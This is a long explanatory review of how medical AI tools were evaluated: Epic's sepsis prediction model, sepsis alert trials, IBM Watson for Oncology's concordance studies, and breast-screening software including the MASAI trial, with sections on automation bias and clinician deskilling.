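Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version replaced the single weighted sum with a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function at about the same time. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use.

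Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
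| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. Leakage was also a much smaller problem. When the team counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. But the Sepsis-3 label depends on clinicians, since a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody orders both a culture and antibiotics. If the staff and the model both overlook a patient with sepsis, the evaluation counts the patient as a correct negative.

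The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, because the model is unreliable then if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). One hospital also can't simply copy another's threshold. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of the cases.

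The choice of patients also affects the AUC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 from a silent trial of the new version on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system. But 68% of those patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The first Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with today's 0.9 exaggerates the improvement. The side-by-side test at four health systems is better evidence of the improvement.

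Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, which identified between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, so a vendor could truthfully report any of the three AUCs.

All of these AUCs use one score per patient, but nurses get alerts throughout a patient's stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals that had not trained it on their own data. They first used a single score for each patient, taking the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This calculation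 leaves out a false alarm on Monday in a patient who develops sepsis on Thursday. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

They then tested, for every hour of every stay, how well the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals limit alert fatigue by muting further alerts for a while after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUC of at least 0.75 when they checked individual predictions against the next 4 or 12 hours, perhaps because their hospitals had trained the model locally. But a hospital needs the hourly figures to know how many useless alerts its nurses will see.

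In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

From August to December 2019, the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland tested the original model in a randomised trial, showing doctors and pharmacists the alerts for some patients and silencing them for the others. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients with visible alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days, they also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

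Barey told Siwicki that these patients had shorter stays and lived longer. But Hospital Healthcare notes that the differences in deaths (P = 0.086) and length of stay (P = 0.124) could be due to chance. The trial also ended early because the results looked good, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Yasir Tarabichi, who led it, objected in a statement from Case Western Reserve University that other studies had assessed the score without considering how hospitals would use it. His trial gives that objection some support. A score that ranks patients poorly may still speed up treatment if a doctor and a pharmacist are ready to respond, at least in one emergency department.

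Weaker study designs can produce more impressive results. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis and 20 deaths before the alerts. If the alerts then lead doctors to diagnose 50 milder cases, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alerts saved no one.

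There is stronger evidence for TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it over two years. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the main study, by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), which included 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% with confirmation in that time and 17.6% without it.

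The study shows that clinicians used the system on a large scale and that patients did better when clinicians responded quickly to its alerts. It can't establish that the alerts saved lives, because response times weren't randomized. A ward with enough nurses may confirm alerts sooner and also provide better care in other ways. If clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients, however, the study could understate the benefit of a quick response.

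*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS. It contrasts TREWS with the Epic model, for which staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. Involving clinicians in the design may well have helped, but the two tools also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

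*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia. It was a stepped-wedge cluster-randomised trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. All 45 wards began with the alerts hidden, and about every two months another five started showing them. The alert was a simple rule with no machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

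Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. The 90-day in-hospital death rate was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. Yet the main analysis found that alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The invented figures below show how both can be true.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 240 deaths in 8,000 (3.0%) | 51 deaths in 2,000 (2.55%) |
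| Second year | 80 deaths in 2,000 (4.0%) | 272 deaths in 8,000 (3.4%) |
| Total | 320 deaths in 10,000 (3.2%) | 323 deaths in 10,000 (3.2%) |

In this example, alerts reduce deaths by 15% in each year, but the benefit doesn't appear in the combined totals because most patients with alerts arrive in the second year, when patients are sicker. Something similar may have happened in SCREEN, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. About 12% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others.

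Adjusting for time is therefore right in principle, but the 15% depends on how well the statistical model made that adjustment. The pandemic affected some wards more than others, and the hospitals turned some into intensive care units during the trial. The analysis also found possible harms. Patients in the alert group had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel disease that antibiotics can trigger.

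SCREEN still provides better evidence of cause and effect than the TREWS study, because it randomized when each ward got the alerts. It also counted deaths among all admitted patients, so diagnosing more cases of mild sepsis could not have improved the result. But along with the alerts, the wards got staff training and a set procedure for responding, and the trial can't separate their effects. The trial also tested a three-sign rule, so its result can't be carried over to Epic's model. In April 2026, Dutta and colleagues were still calling for research into whether the revised version of that model helps patients.

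## Watson for Oncology

Researchers can check a sepsis alert against whether the patient developed sepsis. Treatment advice is harder to check, because a cancer patient gets only one of the possible treatments and nobody sees how the others would have turned out. IBM marketed Watson for Oncology, software that advised doctors on cancer treatment, mainly by citing evidence that its advice matched what doctors had chosen without it.

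A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details, and the software sorted treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended), with journal articles to read alongside. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation published in Scientific American, puts the price of IBM's Watson health products at $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products a hospital bought. About three years after sales began, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. Only two American hospitals had adopted it, and it sold better in India and Southeast Asia.

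### One hospital's preferences

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which had agreed in 2012 to train Watson for Oncology, told the software which treatment to recommend for each kind of patient. The software searched the literature separately, for articles to display with the recommendation. IBM's marketing, however, gave the impression that the software worked out its advice from millions of articles and patient records.

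Watson's recommendations did not always match the studies it displayed to support them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that the software sometimes recommended a taxane (a type of chemotherapy) for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The supporting study covered patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could not find out why the software had chosen the drug, whereas MYCIN let users type HOW to see how it had reached a conclusion.

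STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers train the software on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what it should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, when there was little evidence for any option. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one of the doctors said. Andrew Seidman, a lead trainer, defended using the hospital's judgement in such cases, saying its doctors had treated thousands of patients and could help colleagues who rarely saw a particular cancer. That is a reasonable argument for sharing their opinions, but it meant that a green label could rest on either a large trial or the views of a few people.

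The training cases were also partly or wholly invented. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes IBM slides from July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering confirmed that it had started with real past cases in 2014 and that IBM had then preferred invented ones. The hospital explained that treatment standards were changing so fast that old records would have taught the software outdated care.

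This is a good reason not to copy old treatment decisions, but an invented patient has no outcome, so the software could not learn from such cases whether a treatment worked. Doctors who invent patients may also leave out the complications that make real ones difficult. IBM also described the training differently in public. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

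IBM said that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the software before hospitals used it. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports that agreement between the software and doctors there exceeded 90% for 103 breast cancer patients. Such a result mostly shows that the software had learned its trainers' preferences. External validation was needed to find out whether doctors elsewhere would agree with its recommendations.

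### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston set out to build its own adviser, the Oncology Expert Advisor, with IBM's technology in a $62 million project led by the cancer scientist Lynda Chin. Accounts of Watson's failure in medicine often cite this project, but the adviser was a different product from Watson for Oncology.

The University of Texas System published an audit of the project in January 2017. The trade magazine CIO reports that the university had paid IBM almost $40 million and the consultancy PwC over $21 million, nearly all of it without board approval. The hospital and IBM signed the first contract in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project began with a single group of blood disorders, added five types of leukaemia after eight months and added lung cancer two years later. In 2016 the hospital moved to Epic's record software, and nobody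 adapted the adviser to it. By September 2016, no doctor was using the adviser to treat patients, and IBM and the university had agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned that their report was not an opinion on whether the system worked, which a consultant was reviewing separately. They found that the project had paid invoices for services it had not received. Chin disputed this in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, saying the contractors had delivered what the project needed, though not exactly what the contracts had specified 18 months earlier. The university's chancellor thought the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised targets. The audit establishes that an expensive project never reached patients, but not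 that the system gave bad medical advice, and it is not evidence about Watson for Oncology.

### Agreement with a tumour board

The usual test of Watson for Oncology was a concordance study. Researchers took patients whose treatment a tumour board (a meeting of cancer specialists) had already decided, ran the software on the same cases and calculated

concordance = cases in which the board's treatment was green or orange / all cases

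The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported 93% concordance across 638 breast cancers at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore. Its authors included Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, and several IBM employees. In a critique, *Journal Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera re-examined the figures and found much less agreement.

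| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Board's original choice was green | 46% |
| Board's original choice was green or orange | 73% |
| Green or orange, after the board reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, but the software ran in 2016 with newer knowledge. The researchers therefore asked the board to reconsider the cases where the two had disagreed, without seeing the software's advice. About three-quarters of those disagreements disappeared. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a company post about the early results, presents the increase in agreement as evidence that the software had kept up with the science.

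Some of Manipal's increase in concordance may well reflect changes in the science. But the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed with the software, so the second review could only raise concordance. Suppose two treatments are equally good for every patient, the software always lists the first, and the board picks one by tossing a coin. They agree in 50% of cases. If the board tosses again for the other 50%, half of those will now match, and concordance rises to 75% with no change in the science. The MYCIN studies found that specialists disagree about hard cases, so some of Manipal's increase could have come about in the same way.

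Coiera had other objections. Counting orange treatments makes a match easier, and the paper did not say how many the software listed. QMR's long lists raised the same problem. The study also left out four rare types of breast cancer that the software had not been trained on. Two oncology fellows read the records and typed in the relevant facts, which may have been the harder part of the job.

### Why agreement varied

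Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea. The hospital's team chose a green treatment for 27 of them (41.5%) and a green or orange one for 57 (87.7%). How well the software did depends almost entirely on whether orange treatments count as agreement.

For half of the 38 patients without a green match, the Korean doctors preferred S-1, a drug used routinely in Korea but not in the United States. For another 11, the doctors and the software chose different drug combinations for a particular genetic type of tumour. Three patients turned down a drug that the national insurance did not cover, and three wanted to join a clinical trial. Only two disagreements arose because the software did not account for a complicated medical history. Most of these cases reflect where the patient lived, so counting them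 all as medical errors by either side would be wrong. But recommending a drug is of little use if the patient can't afford it, even when the evidence for it is good.

Agreement was lower still in other places. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled the stomach cancer patients from Incheon with those from a Chinese study and found a green or orange match for 62 of 107. Subtracting the 57 matches in Incheon leaves five out of 42 in China, or 12%. At a hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with the software in about 33% of cases. They complained to IBM that it relied too much on American studies, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The Copenhagen study was never published, so it's impossible to check how the doctors counted agreement.

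Agreement varied by cancer type even within one hospital. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reports agreement at Manipal of 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer. Agreement is likely to be high where one treatment is clearly best and guidelines everywhere recommend it. It falls where several options are reasonable, or where a patient's age and other illnesses count for more. At Manipal it was only 45% for breast cancer that had spread.

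Across the seven studies with full figures, Zhou and colleagues found that doctors chose a treatment the software marked green in 55% of 1,738 cases, orange in 29%, and red in almost 10%. Either the doctors or the software probably made some serious mistakes in the red cases, but a concordance study can't show which.

### Why agreement is not benefit

Suppose that a program names one treatment for each of 1,000 patients and agrees with the doctors on 930. Those 930 would have received the same treatment without it, so any benefit from better choices has to come from the other 70. If the doctors change their minds in 20 of these cases, and the change helps 12 patients and harms eight, the program has helped four more patients than it has harmed. A concordance study would count the 70 disagreements but would not measure how many treatments changed or whether the changes helped. A program that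 always agreed with the doctors would score 100% but could not improve any treatment. Similarly, a scientist would gain little from an assistant that always proposed the experiment already planned.

Vincent The, whose Dutch company was helping IBM introduce Watson for Oncology, told STAT that he didn't care about concordance, meaning how often the software agreed with doctors. He wanted to know whether it would challenge their thinking.

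Concordance is easier to justify as a measure where specialists are scarce. S. P. Somashekhar said that for every case Manipal's tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed the software almost every time. If it reliably matched a good tumour board, patients there could gain a lot. But to support that use, IBM would have needed to test the software with generalists entering the data and with the drugs available in Mongolia. A 93% match in Bangalore, with oncology fellows entering the data, is weak evidence that the software was safe for generalists to follow.

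Researchers had better designs available. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, had oncologists judge the software's recommended treatments against those that patients at a Bangkok hospital had received. Where the two differed but both were acceptable, the oncologists preferred the software's choice in 18 cases and the hospital's in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This design at least allows for the software being right and the doctor wrong. Researchers can also measure whether the software changes decisions. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a study of a different breast cancer program, OncoDoc2, in which the tumour board's decisions matched the program's advice in 72.9% of cases without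 it and 93.4% with it. Neither design shows whether patients lived longer.

### The slides that STAT published

In July 2018 STAT reported on parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had given in June and July 2017. Norden wrote that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the software recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." Norden blamed the problems on the small number of invented training cases, which IBM had chosen "without statistical input", and on advice that departed from national guidelines.

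The slides are good evidence that managers at Watson Health knew of dangerous errors while the company was promoting the software. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside IBM knows how many recommendations the examples came from. They also don't mention any injured patients. In *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, Morris (2018) wrote in *Fortune* that "no patients were harmed". This goes further than the evidence, because injuries could have occurred without being reported in the two slide presentations. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was a test case, not a real person.

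STAT also went slightly beyond its documents when it reported that IBM's studies "were designed to generate favorable results". Norden's slide described them only as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". That description is damning and fits the one-sided second review at Manipal, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the method to mislead. Norden was an author of the Manipal study and, around the time of the slides, was also promoting concordance results from India, Thailand and Korea on IBM's website.

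Norden advised against a stricter test at that point. He called a rigorous study "a very high-risk endeavor" that could embarrass the company and damage its business, since IBM was already selling the software around the world. In public he had argued that a trial was unnecessary, because nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But the benefit of a parachute is obvious, while the difference between two plausible cancer treatments may be a few extra survivors in every hundred patients, which no doctor can see without a careful comparison. IBM could have made that comparison with less risk to its business before it started selling the software.

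### IBM's response and the end of the business

IBM told *Fortune* that STAT's report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The company said it had released 11 updates in the past year and added national guidelines for several cancers. These changes may have fixed some of the errors, but IBM did not publish a test showing that they had.

In August 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* found that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly replied in a statement, reproduced in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, that research had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions, and that IBM's cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals and health organisations. Those totals covered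 three products. His two specific examples of successful use, at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the University of North Carolina, both concerned Watson for Genomics, which interprets tumour DNA.

Choi and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that following Watson for Oncology's advice helped patients with advanced stomach cancer live longer. In 2022, IBM sold its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which made it a separate company called Merative.

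## Breast-screening software

Breast-screening software is easier to check against patient outcomes than Watson's treatment advice was. If a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as normal and cancer is found a year later, the screening may have missed it. In 1998, American clinics began using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and its use spread before anyone had tracked outcomes in large numbers of screened women. Swedish researchers tested a newer AI system in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

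### Marks on American mammograms

Computer-aided detection software searches a mammogram for patterns such as tiny calcium deposits and marks them for the radiologist, who decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 based on promising results from test sets of stored mammograms.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a later study of this type, shows why such results are hard to interpret. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had come to light after a normal screening. With the software's marks, they caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. A quarter of the women in the test set had cancer. In ordinary screening, only about five in 1,000 do, so the same changes would give

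extra cancers found: 5 × (0.421 − 0.322) = 0.5

extra healthy women recalled: 995 × (0.239 − 0.169) = 70

or about 140 needless recalls for each extra cancer. These cancers were unusually hard to see, so this is only a rough guide to ordinary screening.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for the software by 2002, and that radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms by 2008. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of the software's effect in ordinary clinics, published in 2007. His team linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities started using the software during the study period, 1998 to 2002.

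| Seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Radiologists using the software recalled more women and ordered more biopsies but found almost exactly as many cancers. The number of false marks helps to explain this. The software made up to four marks on an average mammogram, or 4,000 per 1,000 mammograms, while the recall rate rose by 31 per 1,000. Recalling women for just one in every 130 false marks would have been enough to produce that increase.

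Radiologists could also learn little from the marks. In the 19-radiologist study, the software marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms but marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had it. Radiologists who learn to dismiss nearly every mark will probably dismiss some correct ones too, as doctors do with drug alerts.

Fenton's study could not rule out a benefit. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could be real or due to chance. Other changes at the seven facilities might also have affected the results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet in which the software helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls.

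Later, larger research was less encouraging. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of about 626,000 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. Clinics had not assigned the software at random, but a benefit large enough to justify using it on most American mammograms should have appeared in the data. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that Fenton had called it unfortunate that the software spread so widely before its benefits were certain.

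### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

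The danger in this arrangement is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI used in MASAI on stored Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. The rest, about one in eight, would have gone to a single radiologist.

The trial's results suggest that the benefits outweighed this danger. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' performance. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

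| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support and had 44% less reading to do. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would have cut the reading by 50%, so only about one in ten can have been read twice.

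### Why interval cancers matter more

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew afterwards. They tend to be aggressive, so a programme that prevents them is probably catching dangerous cancers in time.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and finding one of these (overdiagnosis) leads to treatment she did not need. Sensitivity has the same weakness as a measure of benefit, because every extra cancer found raises it, even a harmless one.

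Sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), even if every extra cancer found with AI had been harmless and interval cancers, which count as misses, had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. That rise is more than two-thirds of the improvement in the trial.

Gommers and colleagues therefore made interval cancers the trial's main measure. They decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading narrowly met this criterion. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

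Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82, compared with 93 without), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. For example, 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group. That is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

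For every 1,000 women, AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found at screening and 0.21 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found. The other six might have been found at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, or they might never have caused illness. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but slow-growing cancers can fit that description too. Comparing women screened with and without AI at their next screening would help, because if AI had caught cancers early, the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

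The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths. That rate is a better stand-in than the number of cancers found, but the trial did not show a clear reduction in it.

The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists further limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of the scores and marks. Because the comparison was with double reading, the trial doesn't show what the AI would add in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

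The newer software may not be the only reason for the better results in Sweden, since the AI also had a different role there. But the Swedish researchers randomised the women, compared the AI with normal practice and waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. American regulators and insurers had required none of this before the older software became routine. Many Swedish regions have now begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and they have good evidence on whether it misses more cancers.

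### Automation bias

Software can mislead a radiologist into accepting a false mark or looking less carefully where there is no mark. Both are forms of automation bias. The second might explain why radiologists in Lehman's study caught fewer cancers with the software, though the study did not test this explanation.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez reviews, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, weighted by their shares of those 40 cases.

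| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions themselves were right in 70% of these cases, so the less experienced radiologists did worse than if they had copied every one. In general, if software is right in a share *q* of cases,

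user's accuracy = *q* × (accuracy when the software is right) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

If the software were right 95% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would reach about 77% accuracy, assuming they responded to its advice in the same way. They might well trust better software more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

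The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to patients. A rating one step away from the correct one counted as an error even if it would not have changed the woman's care. The radiologists also did not rate the same mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may simply have been difficult.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that did include this comparison. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but both experiments found that the least experienced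 readers were the easiest to mislead. A company that tests a research assistant only with senior scientists could therefore underestimate how often it will mislead their students.

Users can also fail to benefit from software that outperforms them. Good advice from a language model helps clinicians only if they can tell it from bad advice. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

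In the Norwegian study, the AI gave its highest score, 10, to 45% of interval cancers, on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. Yet in the MASAI trial, the estimated reduction in interval cancers was only 12%. Radiologists could not have caught all of the 45%, because most women with a score of 10 are healthy and recalling them all would overwhelm the clinics. A newer version of the AI gave a score of 10 to more of the cancers that screening had found (93.5% instead of 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers. An update can therefore improve a product's accuracy figures without making it better at finding the cancers that radiologists miss.

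### Unaided skill after using AI

Doctors who come to rely on software may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspected growths, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

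| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused without the AI. They also point out that this could distort randomised trials of such software. A trial at these clinics in the later period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with the AI, although doctors had found more adenomas before the AI was introduced.

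The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

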